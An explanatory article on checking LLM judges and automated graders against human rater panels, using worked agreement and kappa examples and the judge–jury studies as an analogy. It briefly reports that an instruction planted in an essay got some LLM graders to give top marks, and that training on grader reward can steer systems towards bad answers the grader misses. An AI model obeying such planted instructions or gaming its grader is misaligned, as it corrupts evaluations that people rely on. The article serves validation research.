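# Validating automated graders and LLM judges against human rater panels

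## Graders, judges and the human ratings they are checked against

An automated grader assigns a score or label to an AI system's output, which people used to do by reading each output. It may be a few lines of code that compare an answer with a key, a statistical model fitted to human examiners' marks, or a large language model (LLM) instructed to rate outputs, called an LLM judge. The instructions often include a rubric, a written list of criteria, sometimes weighted. *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the usual reason for automating grading: human grading is slow and expensive, and the number of evaluations keeps growing.

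Anyone who replaces human raters with an automated grader needs to know whether its ratings can stand in for theirs. The usual check is to have both rate the same items. The people in that comparison form the panel, and their combined rating for an item, for example by majority vote, is the reference label. How often the grader matches the reference label is easy to count but harder to interpret, because the meaning depends on how the grader will be used and how far the panel can be trusted.

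### From answer keys to LLM judges

The simplest grader is exact matching, which passes an output if it is the same as a stored answer. This works for multiple-choice questions and sums with one numerical result, but not for tasks such as essays, where a good answer can take many forms.

Schools faced that problem long before AI developers did. Project Essay Grade began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964, and its founder, Ellis Page, described the method a few years later. At least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by high-school students. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, a program measured 30 features of each text, and a regression found the weights that best predicted the teachers' ratings. Page coined the words "trin" and "prox" in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. A trin is a quality that matters in itself to a human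 reader, such as apt choice of words. A prox is a feature that a computer can count and that correlates with a trin, such as the share of uncommon words. Average word length alone correlated at 0.51 with the teachers' ratings of overall quality, and all 30 features together reached 0.71, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

Page then used weights from one set of essays to grade 138 essays by other students, and printed the correlations among five judges (four teachers and the computer) under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and the computer's did not stand out. But the program largely ignored word order. Shuffling the words within each sentence of an essay would have left most of its counts, and so presumably most of its grade, unchanged, though no teacher would have passed it. The project had critics from the start, including Davis (1965),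 whose *Look Upon Ayodha* examined its first papers for the Educational Testing Service (ETS). Computer grading was also too expensive at the time, and Page largely set the work aside for about two decades. Education Week (1995) reported that in new trials in the early 1990s, he and his colleagues found the computer better at predicting essay scores than individual human judges or small groups of them.

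ETS later ran its own trained engine, e-rater. Developers fit such engines to human ratings, but a prompted LLM has no such link to human raters unless someone fine-tunes it on rated examples. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) treats this difference as a reason to ask for more evidence when an LLM does the scoring. It compares e-rater with an early GPT-4 that had the rubric but no sample essays. On essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, weighted kappa with human raters (an agreement measure for ordered scores, with 1 as perfect) was 0.88 for e-rater and 0.76 for GPT-4. On TOEFL, a test of English, the two were close, at 0.60 and 0.55. That GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results don't show how large the gap would be with a current model.

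An LLM judge is convenient because a new grading task requires a new prompt instead of hundreds of hand-marked essays. The judge can label an answer pass or fail, score it on a scale, count its mistakes, or compare two answers and name the better one. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems, from 45 pairs for ten systems to 190 for twenty. Scoring each answer separately takes fewer judgments but can miss small differences. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges often pick a winner from a pair even when their own average scores for the two answers are nearly equal, so a forced choice can overstate the evidence for a difference in quality.

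*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) led to the rapid adoption of LLM judges. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 voted on the same pairs. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

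In the same experiment, the two rates fell to 66% and 63% when ties were counted. Agreement between GPT-4 and the labellers rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality, so the headline figure depended partly on which models were compared.

### Two hundred answers

Suppose a developer has 200 answers from a chatbot, and a human panel rates each one pass or fail by majority vote, passing 120 and failing 80. An LLM judge then rates the same answers. They form a validation set because the developer didn't use any of them to write or tune the judge's prompt. The judge passes 108 of the 120 answers the panel passed and 20 of the 80 it failed.

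| | Grader: pass | Grader: fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel: pass | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Panel: fail | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

The agreement rate is the share of items on which the two give the same label: (108 + 60) / 200 = 0.84.

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, with the panel's majority vote standing in for the truth about which answers are good. Here sensitivity is 108 / 120 = 0.90 and specificity is 60 / 80 = 0.75. The grader is lenient, since it wrongly passes one bad answer in four but wrongly fails only one good answer in ten. The overall agreement of 0.84 doesn't show this difference.

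Some of the agreement would arise even if the grader never read the answers. The panel passes 120 / 200 = 0.60 of them and the grader passes 128 / 200 = 0.64. If the two handed out their labels independently at those rates, both would say "pass" on 0.60 × 0.64 = 0.384 of the items and both would say "fail" on 0.40 × 0.36 = 0.144. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.528. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

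κ = (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) = 0.312 / 0.472 ≈ 0.66

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative when two raters agree less often than expected by chance. A grader that passed every answer would agree with this panel on 60% of them but have a kappa of 0. One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common passing answers are.

The same correction can be applied roughly to the MT-Bench figures. Zheng and colleagues put agreement between two random judges at 50% without ties and 33% with them. Correcting for those baselines turns GPT-4's 85% agreement without ties into 0.70 and its 66% with ties into 0.49. Newer models have not improved much on 0.49. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, including frontier models of early 2026, and got kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. Raw agreement was higher,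 at 79% to 85%, and they attribute the gap to chance. Chance seems to be only part of the explanation, since their raw rate excludes ties and their kappa appears to include them.

Agreement also varies widely by task. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 LLMs on 20 data sets that already had human ratings. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on one set about following instructions and −0.24 on one about the safety of conversations. The second figure should be treated with caution because individual human raters reached only 0.27 with their own group's verdict on that set, and the researchers filled in a random label when a model refused to rate sensitive material, as sometimes happened. Still, GPT-4o averaged 0.28 over the sets with categorical labels, which is far from "on par with humans". Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against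 human ratings of the particular task before using it. Frontier models still need this check. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher kappa on JudgeBench, a set of harder questions with objectively correct answers, than on MT-Bench (0.84 against 0.51), while Llama 3.3 70B had a lower one (0.28 against 0.47).

### What the grader is for

Whether 0.84 is good enough has no answer until somebody states the use.

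If the developer wants to compare systems, the grader's errors on single answers matter little as long as its error rates are the same for every system. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75, the grader passes 64% of answers from a system that the panel would pass 60% of the time, and 70.5% from one that the panel would pass 70% of the time. The gap shrinks, but the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if a third system's bad answers are so well written that the grader catches only half of them. If the panel would pass 55% of that system's answers, the grader passes 72%, and the worst of the three systems ranks first. Evidence for this use therefore has to cover each system separately.

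*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an experiment with teams of LLM agents. The researchers wanted to count false assertions, but the question they gave the judge covered any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. The miscounts were correlated with the treatment being tested, so they biased the comparison instead of just adding noise. Three capable judges made the same error under the same scoring, so a better model would not have helped.

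Random variation in the judge also matters here, mainly when models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, ran each judge-based metric ten times on 200 instances per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

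Screening is different because each decision counts by itself. A developer who shows users only the answers that the grader passes would release 128 of the 200, and the panel had failed 20 of those (about 16%). That may be tolerable if the problem is clumsy prose, but probably not if the answers give medical advice. Validating a grader for screening therefore requires measuring its sensitivity and specificity, weighing them by how much harm each kind of error does, and checking how it handles odd inputs. Casabianca and colleagues describe engines that flag off-topic or copied essays for a human to score. They also warn that a test-taker can write an instruction in the essay telling the LLM to give it the top mark, which worked on some models when they tried it.

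Graders also supply reward in training, where the system learns to produce whatever scores well. *FairJudge* (2026) lists both this and evaluation as standard uses of LLM judges. Supplying reward is the most demanding of the three uses because training can steer a system towards the kind of bad answer that the grader fails to catch. Checking the grader only on a validation set from before training would not detect this, so the panel has to rate fresh outputs as training proceeds.

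### Steady, valid, correct

In measurement, reliability means getting the same result when a measurement is repeated, and validity means measuring the right thing. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable, but its readings are wrong.

LLM judges do not always give the same verdict when they grade the same answer again. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran judges three times over MT-Bench, and the most consistent of them gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, makes a large difference. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Casabianca and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores varied even at temperature 0, while those of a fine-tuned Llama model did not.

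An LLM judge can give consistent scores and still be biased or agree poorly with human raters. Consistency is easy to measure, which makes it tempting to report instead of better evidence. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of any judge, at 0.992. It was also the judge most affected by the order of the two answers, and the rate at which it chose the first was 19 percentage points away from an even 50%. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a similar result for two small models. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its score exactly in 97.3% of cases, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but its scores tracked human ratings less well. On mathematics, LLaMA's correlation with human ratings was only 0.03.

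A valid grader must do more than agree with human raters. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a judge. Its verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality, and it should change when a small edit does. Judges that did well on the first condition averaged 0.945 on it and 0.319 on the second. The researchers also built a model that reads only surface form, and it reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A grader can therefore match many of that benchmark's human votes without understanding the content, much as Page's program matched human ratings using word lengths and commas.

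Researchers usually validate LLM judges by correlating their ratings with human ones, but *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that the human ratings may not be valid either, because researchers agree so little on how to collect them. People and LLMs can also agree because they make the same mistake. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), both shift their preferences towards answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers are correct. Human votes can also change. When Zheng and colleagues showed labellers a GPT-4 verdict that differed from their own, the labellers were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases.

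For the 200 answers, 0.84 is the grader's agreement with the majority of one panel. The 20 answers that the grader passed and the panel failed all count as the grader's errors, even those the panel may have misread and the grader judged correctly.

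## What the judge–jury studies did and found

Courts provide an older and much larger version of this comparison. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked trial judges across the United States how they would have decided criminal cases that went to a jury. Their book, *The American Jury* (1966), covers 3,576 trials and 555 judges. Judge and jury sat through the same trial, and there was no answer key to show which was right. A developer who has only a grader and a panel also lacks an answer key.

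*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of the study using data from 318 trials in 2000 and 2001. The National Center for State Courts had collected the data in Los Angeles, Maricopa County (Phoenix), the Bronx and Washington, D.C., for a project on juries that fail to reach a verdict.

| | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
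| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |

The first and last rows add up to an agreement rate of 78% for the 1950s trials and 75% for the later ones. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would turn up about one time in six.

The later study asked judges for their own verdict and their view of the evidence before the jury came back, so the jury's decision could not sway them. It also gave questionnaires to jurors and lawyers. Kalven and Zeisel had only the judges' answers, so all their findings about why juries decided as they did came from judges.

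### Trials without a verdict

A jury whose members cannot agree is a hung jury, and the trial ends without a verdict. This happened in 5.5% of the 1950s trials, and the agreement rate depends on what one does with them. Judge and jury both acquitted in 13.4% of all trials and both convicted in 62.0%, which makes 75.4% if every hung jury counts as a disagreement. Kalven and Zeisel instead counted half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals, which raises agreement to 78%. Leaving the hung juries out altogether gives 75.4 / 94.5, or 80%. (Eisenberg and colleagues describe the 75.4% as excluding hung juries, but the percentages in their table are shares of all trials.)

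*The Hung Jury*, an article by Valerie Hans and colleagues, describes the even split as novel and, some might argue, questionable. Kalven and Zeisel took it from an experienced prosecutor, who guessed that about half of such cases eventually ended in conviction. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) found no serious rationale for it and dropped hung juries from its own analysis of the 2000–2001 data. In those trials 8.8% of juries hung, and the same three rules give agreement rates of 70%, 75% and 77%. The gap between the two periods therefore also depends on the rule, ranging from about five percentage points to about three.

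The definition of "the same verdict" matters at least as much. A defendant often faces several charges, and the table counts two convictions as agreement even if the judge and jury would convict on different charges. If convictions count as agreement only when they are on the same charge, agreement in the 1950s trials falls to about 70%.

Even the highest agreement rate, 80%, is less impressive after correcting for chance. In the trials that reached a verdict, judges would have convicted 83.5% of defendants and juries convicted 67.9%. Chance agreement at those rates is 0.835 × 0.679 + 0.165 × 0.321 = 0.62, which gives a Cohen's kappa of (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.47. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, reports this value and a kappa of 0.38 for the later trials, and calls both agreement rates "quite modest". The grader in the running example had a higher agreement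 rate, 0.84, and a higher kappa, 0.66. Its kappa was higher partly because its panel passed only 60% of answers, which lowered chance agreement. At the courts' level of chance agreement, 0.84 would correspond to a kappa of 0.58.

### Which way the disagreements lean

When judge and jury disagreed, the judge was usually harsher. In 602 of the 1950s trials that reached a verdict, the jury acquitted a defendant the judge would have convicted, while the reverse happened in only 79.

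McNemar's test checks whether a split like this could be luck. It ignores every case on which the two deciders agree, since those cases cannot show which of them is harsher. If neither decider leans, each remaining case is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. With *b* disagreements in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time without a real lean. The 1950s trials give about 402. The later trials, with 51 disagreements against 16, give 18.3. Both are far beyond anything chance would plausibly produce.

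In the running example, the grader's 12 wrong fails and 20 wrong passes give (20 − 12)² / 32 = 2.0, for a p-value of 0.16. Calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly, which is safer with so few disagreements, gives 0.22. Neither result is significant at the 5% level. With the same proportions, reaching that level would take 62 disagreements. At this grader's 16% disagreement rate, that means rating about 390 answers instead of 200.

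This is consistent with the earlier finding that the grader wrongly passes one bad answer in four and wrongly fails one good answer in ten. McNemar's test compares the number of wrong passes (20) with the number of wrong fails (12). The difference between them equals the difference between the grader's 128 passes and the panel's 120, so the test checks whether the grader passes more answers overall than the panel does. That depends on the mix of good and bad answers as well as on the grader. If 160 of the 200 answers had been good, the same error rates would have produced 16 wrong fails and 10 wrong passes, and the grader would have looked stricter than the panel.

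Farrell and Givelber calculated how often juries disagreed with each kind of decision by the judge. In the 1950s, juries acquitted 21% of the defendants whom the judge would have convicted and convicted 14% of those whom the judge would have acquitted. In 2000–2001, the first figure was again 21%, but the second had risen to 33%. Juries were now more likely to depart from a judge's acquittal than from a judge's conviction, but in most disagreements the judge would still have convicted a defendant whom the jury acquitted, because judges would have acquitted only 55 of the 289 defendants.

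Kalven and Zeisel also studied civil trials and found a similar agreement rate, but no lean in the disagreements. According to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, judges and juries agreed on who should win in 79% of personal injury cases, and when they disagreed, juries were no more likely than judges to favour the person suing.

### Clear cases and close ones

Kalven and Zeisel asked judges whether the evidence was clear or close only in the second of their two samples, of 1,191 trials, and made little use of the answers when explaining disagreement. Farrell and Givelber made more use of such ratings for the 2000–2001 trials. They used a seven-point scale that ran from evidence strongly favouring the prosecution to evidence strongly favouring the defence, and treated the middle three points as close. Judge and jury agreed in 86% of the cases that were clear by the judges' ratings and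 69% of the close ones.

An overall agreement rate is an average of these two figures, weighted by the proportion of clear cases. The same judges and juries would agree 84% of the time if nine in ten cases were clear, and 72% of the time if two in ten were. A developer can likewise raise a grader's agreement, deliberately or not, by filling the validation set with answers that are obviously good or obviously bad. For the same reason, GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench depended on which models were compared.

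The gap in agreement between clear and close cases was much wider when the jury, rather than the judge, rated how close each case was. By the jury's ratings, judge and jury agreed in 91% of clear cases and 59% of close ones.

Jurors rated how close a trial was after they had reached their verdict, and their ratings were strongly related to it. They acquitted in 53% of the trials they called close and 8% of those they called clear. Since most disagreements were acquittals by the jury, a rating that tracks acquittals will also track disagreement, even if juries are no better than judges at recognising a hard case.

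Eisenberg and colleagues had the same problem when they sorted trials by the strength of the evidence for conviction. The table includes only trials in which the judge and jury disagreed.

| Evidence for conviction | Judge's rating: only judge convicts | Judge's rating: only jury convicts | Jury's rating: only judge convicts | Jury's rating: only jury convicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
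| Medium | 35 | 10 | 37 | 10 |
| Strong | 15 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

When cases are sorted by the judge's rating of the evidence, judges look more lenient than juries on weak evidence and harsher on strong evidence. When cases are sorted by the jury's rating, both patterns disappear or reverse. This is probably because few people want to convict on evidence they have just called weak, or acquit on evidence they have just called strong. At either end of the scale, it is therefore mainly the other decider whose verdict can differ from what the rating suggests. Only the middle row looks the same under both ratings, so it is the table's best evidence that judges are harsher. Eisenberg and colleagues also tried ratings from prosecutors and defence lawyers, who had no verdict to give, and judges were again more likely than juries to convict in virtually every model.

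A case can also be hard because its evidence is complex, but complexity made little difference to agreement. Judge and jury agreed in 76% of the trials whose evidence the judge rated as simple and 81% of those rated as moderately complex. They agreed in only 54% of trials with highly complex evidence, but there were just 13 of these. Kalven and Zeisel had used a similar result to argue that juries understood the evidence. *Jury Research in America* gives their three reasons: disagreement did not grow with difficulty, juries asked more questions and deliberated longer in difficult cases, and confused jurors should err in both directions, whereas these erred almost entirely towards leniency. The third reason is the weakest, because confusion can push all jurors the same way. It would also suggest that civil juries were confused, since their disagreements with judges favoured neither side, even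 though they agreed with judges as often as criminal juries did.

Judge–jury agreement varied more with location than with complexity. It was 88% in Los Angeles and 89% in Maricopa County, but 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. The combined figure of 77% is at least 11 points away from the rate in each court. The direction of disagreement also differed among the courts.

| Court | Agreement | Only judge convicts | Only jury convicts |
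| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 88% | 7 | 1 |
| Maricopa County | 89% | 3 | 6 |
| Bronx | 66% | 16 | 7 |
| Washington, D.C. | 64% | 25 | 2 |

Washington supplied 25 of the 51 cases in which only the judge would have convicted, and it is the only court where the judges' greater tendency to convict is significant by itself at the 5% level. In Maricopa County, juries were more inclined to convict than judges, though nine disagreements are too few to say much. These differences between courts can't be attributed to local juries alone, because lawyers who expect juries to acquit will settle different cases by plea bargain, which changes the mix of cases that go to trial. Comparing judge and jury within one court avoids this problem because both decide the same cases.

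### A higher bar or other values

Kalven and Zeisel thought that juries were more lenient partly because they took "beyond a reasonable doubt" more seriously than judges did. The later data fit this. Where judges rated the evidence at 4 on a seven-point scale of its strength for the prosecution, they would have convicted about 65% of the time, and juries convicted about half the time. At 5, the figures were over 90% for judges and nearly 80% for juries. Eisenberg and colleagues then fitted regressions in which each trial appeared twice, once with the judge's verdict and once with the jury's. Holding constant the rated evidence, the type of charge, the court and the make-up of the jury, having the judge decide raised the probability of conviction by at least 12 percentage points. (Their conclusion says that judges have the "higher" threshold, an evident slip, since their abstract and all their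 results say lower.)

Eisenberg and colleagues cite a 1971 study that points the other way. In it, Rita Simon and Linda Mahan asked judges and jurors to express reasonable doubt as a probability. Judges required 89% certainty of guilt and jurors 79%, which should make jurors more willing to convict. However, people's stated thresholds may be a poor guide to how they vote. The two findings can also both be true if jurors require less certainty but are harder to convince. For example, a juror who needs 79% certainty but finds a police witness unreliable may vote to acquit, while a judge who needs 89% but believes the witness would convict. Conviction rates at a given strength of evidence cannot separate these possibilities, because that strength is either the judge's or the jury's own reading of the evidence.

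The other explanation is that juries bring in values they are legally supposed to leave out. Kalven and Zeisel sorted the judges' written explanations and attributed 54% of disagreements to the evidence, 40% to the jury's feelings about the law or the defendant, and the rest to unequal lawyers and facts that only the judge knew. They proposed that when the evidence is close, doubt "liberates" the jury to follow its feelings, which became known as the liberation hypothesis.

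That evidence is weakened because judges were explaining other people's decisions. In the later study, judges also predicted what the jury would do, and they were right in 214 of 264 trials (81%). This is limited evidence of insight, because predicting a conviction every time would have been right in 185 trials (70%).

Farrell and Givelber tested the hypothesis using jurors' ratings of how fair the law and the legally correct outcome were, how much sympathy they felt for the defendant and how much they worried about the consequences of a conviction. If the hypothesis is correct, these feelings should predict acquittals when the judge would have convicted, especially in close cases. Doubts about the fairness of the law did predict them in cases that judges called close. In cases that jurors called close, none of these feelings predicted such acquittals. Contrary to the hypothesis, jurors reported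 less sympathy for defendants they acquitted than for those they convicted.

The defendant's criminal record was a better predictor. Juries acquitted against the judge's view in 30% of trials where the defendant had no record, compared with 13.5% where the defendant had one. Farrell and Givelber conclude that juries weigh the evidence differently from judges, rather than relying on sentiment when the evidence is close.

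Farrell and Givelber's case against the liberation hypothesis is weaker than it first appears, because the jurors described their feelings after the verdict. That timing probably explains the odd result for sympathy, since someone who has just acquitted a defendant has little reason to worry about what will happen to him. Farrell and Givelber also concede that jurors may not know what moved them. A defendant's clean record is also hard to classify, because it may count as evidence but may also make jurors like him. They cite a reanalysis of the 1950s data by Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair, who found that judges were more likely to think jurors were sympathetic when the defendant had no record. Overall, the studies better support a difference in how judges and juries weigh proof than a difference in values, but they don't show whether juries require stronger proof or believe the prosecution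 less.

### Limits of the comparison

The jury's verdict decided whether the defendant went to prison or went free, while the judge's was recorded on a form and had no effect on the case. Judges may therefore have been less careful, and it is unknown whether they would have decided the same way if their verdicts had counted.

The four courts were not a random sample either. The researchers chose Los Angeles and Washington because of concern about hung juries there, Maricopa County because its judges could allow further evidence and argument when a jury was deadlocked, and the Bronx because it held many trials. Spencer therefore declines to extend his results to other trials, even in the same courts. Critics made a similar complaint about Kalven and Zeisel's sample, though it covered 47 states. Confidentiality rules also kept Eisenberg and colleagues from linking trials to individual judges,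 so they could not tell whether a pattern reflected judges in general or a few severe ones.

The jury's single verdict also doesn't show whether the jurors disagreed. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2008) used the same survey, which asked jurors what they would have decided as a "one-person jury". By the most conservative count, 38% of juries contained at least one juror whose own answer differed from the jury's verdict. So in some of the cases where judge and jury disagreed, the judge may have agreed with a minority of the jurors.

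Above all, neither the judge's verdict nor the jury's establishes whether the defendant was guilty. If both believe a mistaken eyewitness, they can both be wrong and the study still records an agreement. Spencer needs further assumptions to estimate from the agreement rate how often juries were right. Kalven and Zeisel called the judge's view a "baseline representing the law", which treats every disagreement as a departure by the jury. The Supreme Court read their book differently in *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968), which held that states must offer jury trials in serious criminal cases. The Court thought that juries that differ from judges are usually serving one of the purposes for which juries exist.

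### From the courtroom to the grader

Much of the method transfers directly. The developer should collect the grader's and the panel's ratings separately, as the later court study did with its judges, because the labellers in the MT-Bench experiment were often willing to change their votes after seeing GPT-4's. The developer should also report all four cells and the items that fit in none of them. Suppose the developer had started with 210 answers and the LLM judge had refused to rate ten of them. The 168 agreements would be 80% if refusals count as disagreements, 82% if half of them count as agreements, and 84% if the developer excludes them. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced refusals with random labels, which is close to the middle option.

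McNemar's test can be used unchanged. Sorting by difficulty takes some care, because the obvious measure, how divided the panel was, comes from one of the two parties being compared. It is safer to use a difficulty rating from someone who gives no verdict, or a property of the task that is known in advance, such as the number of steps in a mathematics problem. The systems or tasks that the answers come from correspond to the four courts. An overall agreement rate of 0.84 could consist of 0.95 on one chatbot's answers and 0.73 on another's.

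The court studies are a poorer guide to how large a lean to expect from an LLM judge. Their judges were 555 different people, whose individual quirks partly cancelled out. An LLM judge applies the same quirks to all 200 answers, and a new model or a reworded prompt may replace them with others. The developer therefore has to measure the lean again whenever the model or prompt changes.

The developer can also do things the court researchers could not. They can have an LLM judge grade the same answer ten times in a minute to see how often its verdict changes, whereas a trial can't be repeated. They can have panel members rate each answer independently and keep every vote, while jurors deliberate and return one verdict. Plea bargaining decided which cases reached a jury, but the developer can sample at random from the answers the system produces and add hard ones if there are too few to analyse.

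Kalven and Zeisel compared judges with juries. Both had legal authority to decide a criminal case, and neither had learned to imitate the other. The developer of an automated grader usually treats the human panel as the standard and may have rewritten the grader's prompt several times to match earlier human ratings. Agreement on those earlier items would partly reflect how closely the prompt had been fitted to them, which is why the grader is tested on a separate validation set.

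## Assembling the rater panel and the validation set

The developer of a grader has to choose both the raters and the answers they rate. Either choice can raise or lower the agreement rate without any change to the grader.

### Whose judgement the grader should match

The panel should consist of the people whose judgement the grader is supposed to predict. For example, doctors should rate whether medical advice is correct, and patients should rate whether they can follow it. A developer who wants to know both needs two panels and two scores, because an average of the doctors' and patients' ratings predicts neither group's judgement.

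Recent studies have used very different panels. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 practising managers rated a model's responses to management problems. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) used 19 undergraduates to judge answers to mathematics problems, and they first had to pass a test of mathematics and English reading. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 members of the public, recruited through the paid-survey platform Prolific, chose the better of two arguments. The public is a sensible panel for comparing arguments but would be a poor one for judging mathematics answers.

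A grader's measured agreement with humans can depend on who the raters are. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained unusual behaviours into language models and used an LLM judge to decide whether a model's description of itself matched the behaviour. The judge's kappa was 0.61 with the first author and 0.31 with the majority vote of three volunteers. The author may have been a more careful rater. He may also have read the instructions the way the judge did because he knew what the experiment was meant to detect. Two frontier models that rated the same material agreed with him more closely than with the judge, so his reading was probably not unusual. However, the volunteers' kappa is based on only 82 responses.

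Researchers often serve as their own panel because they are available and know the task. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) had only one human rater, its author, who specializes in econometrics. With a single rater, nobody can separate the grader's errors from that person's habits.

### Which answers to rate

A validation set gives an agreement rate that applies to all the outputs a grader will score if it is a random sample of them, rather than a narrower subset. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* used Claude Opus 4.7 to score 480 responses from several models, including Opus 4.7 itself. The author worried that the judge might favour its own model family, but all 50 responses in the human check came from Opus 4.7 under one experimental condition. The check therefore couldn't show whether the judge treated other models differently, which the paper lists as a limitation.

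As on MT-Bench, agreement depends on which systems the sample covers. When *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) recalculated agreement between people and the model judge on subsets of the systems it had tested, agreement fell for the subset of best systems and rose for the subset of most distinct ones. A developer who will use the grader to rank leading systems should therefore validate it on answers from leading systems.

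Random sampling works badly for rare outcomes. Suppose a grader marks one in ten answers in a large batch as a fail. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 fails, so the developer draws 100 answers that the grader passed and 100 that it failed. The panel agrees with 95 of the passes and 60 of the fails, an agreement rate of 155 / 200 = 0.775. But passes are nine times as common as fails in the full batch, so the agreement rate there is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915.

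Specificity changes in the opposite direction. The panel failed 65 of the sampled answers, and the grader caught 60 of them, or 92%. In the full batch, the panel would fail 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 10.5% of answers, and the grader would catch only 6 of those 10.5 percentage points, or 57%. Sampling extra failures is still worthwhile, but the developer has to weight the results to match the full batch before reporting them.

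Kutsyk and Zieliński divided responses by the behaviour, the method that produced the response and the judge's verdict, then drew up to seven from each of 32 groups, for a total of 173. They did not report plain accuracy because it would mostly have reflected these quotas. They reported precision, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that raters confirmed, and recall, also called sensitivity. The quotas distort recall, but they don't distort precision within a group.

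The set also needs borderline answers, chosen without relying on the panel or the grader. In *Tiny Moves*, Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues (2026) deliberately put errors into descriptions of biological pathways (chains of chemical reactions in cells) and tested whether AI systems could repair them. They therefore knew each error's type and intended difficulty in advance and could sample from every combination.

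### How many raters per answer

More raters per answer make each reference label more trustworthy, but a fixed budget then covers fewer answers. The table shows three ways to spend 600 ratings. It assumes that each answer has a correct label, that each rater assigns it 80% of the time and the grader 90% of the time, and that all their errors are independent.

| Raters per answer | Answers | Wrong reference labels | Expected agreement with grader | 95% margin |
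| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 600 | 20% | 74% | ±3.5 points |
| 3 | 200 | 10% | 82% | ±5.4 points |
| 5 | 120 | 6% | 85% | ±6.3 points |

With one rater per answer, the developer gets a fairly precise figure that is 16 points below the grader's true accuracy. Rating more answers would narrow the margin of error but not the shortfall. The shortfall matters less when the developer only needs to choose between two graders, because the same rater mistakes lower both scores. Raters tend to miss the same subtle errors, so in practice a majority of five helps less than it does in the table.

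Some studies have many raters and very few items. The 16 managers rated only ten items, on four qualities each. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, each participant judged ten pairs from a pool of 50, so every pair got about 58 votes, enough to estimate people's preference on each pair very well. The LLM judge matched the majority on 72% of the pairs, but with only 50 pairs, that figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and recruiting more people would barely reduce it.

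Multiple ratings of the same item are not independent observations. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), 15 crowd workers gave 1,318 ratings of analogies written by models. The researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 90 items, and these averages had a correlation of 0.66 with the LLM judge's scores. Even 90 overstates the number of independent observations, because the items covered only 30 concepts, each under three conditions.

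Raters also carry their habits from one answer to the next. If three people rate all 200 answers and two of them are severe, having them rate another 200 won't cancel out their severity. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters per item make statistical tests reliable. On DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the best number of raters per item for one measure rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis tracked raters across items. On a toxicity data set, it rose from 9 to 20. Few developers can afford that many raters per answer, but they can draw the three for each answer from a larger pool. They should also mix raters across batches, because the same study found that using a separate group for each batch adds variation.

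### Blinding and practice

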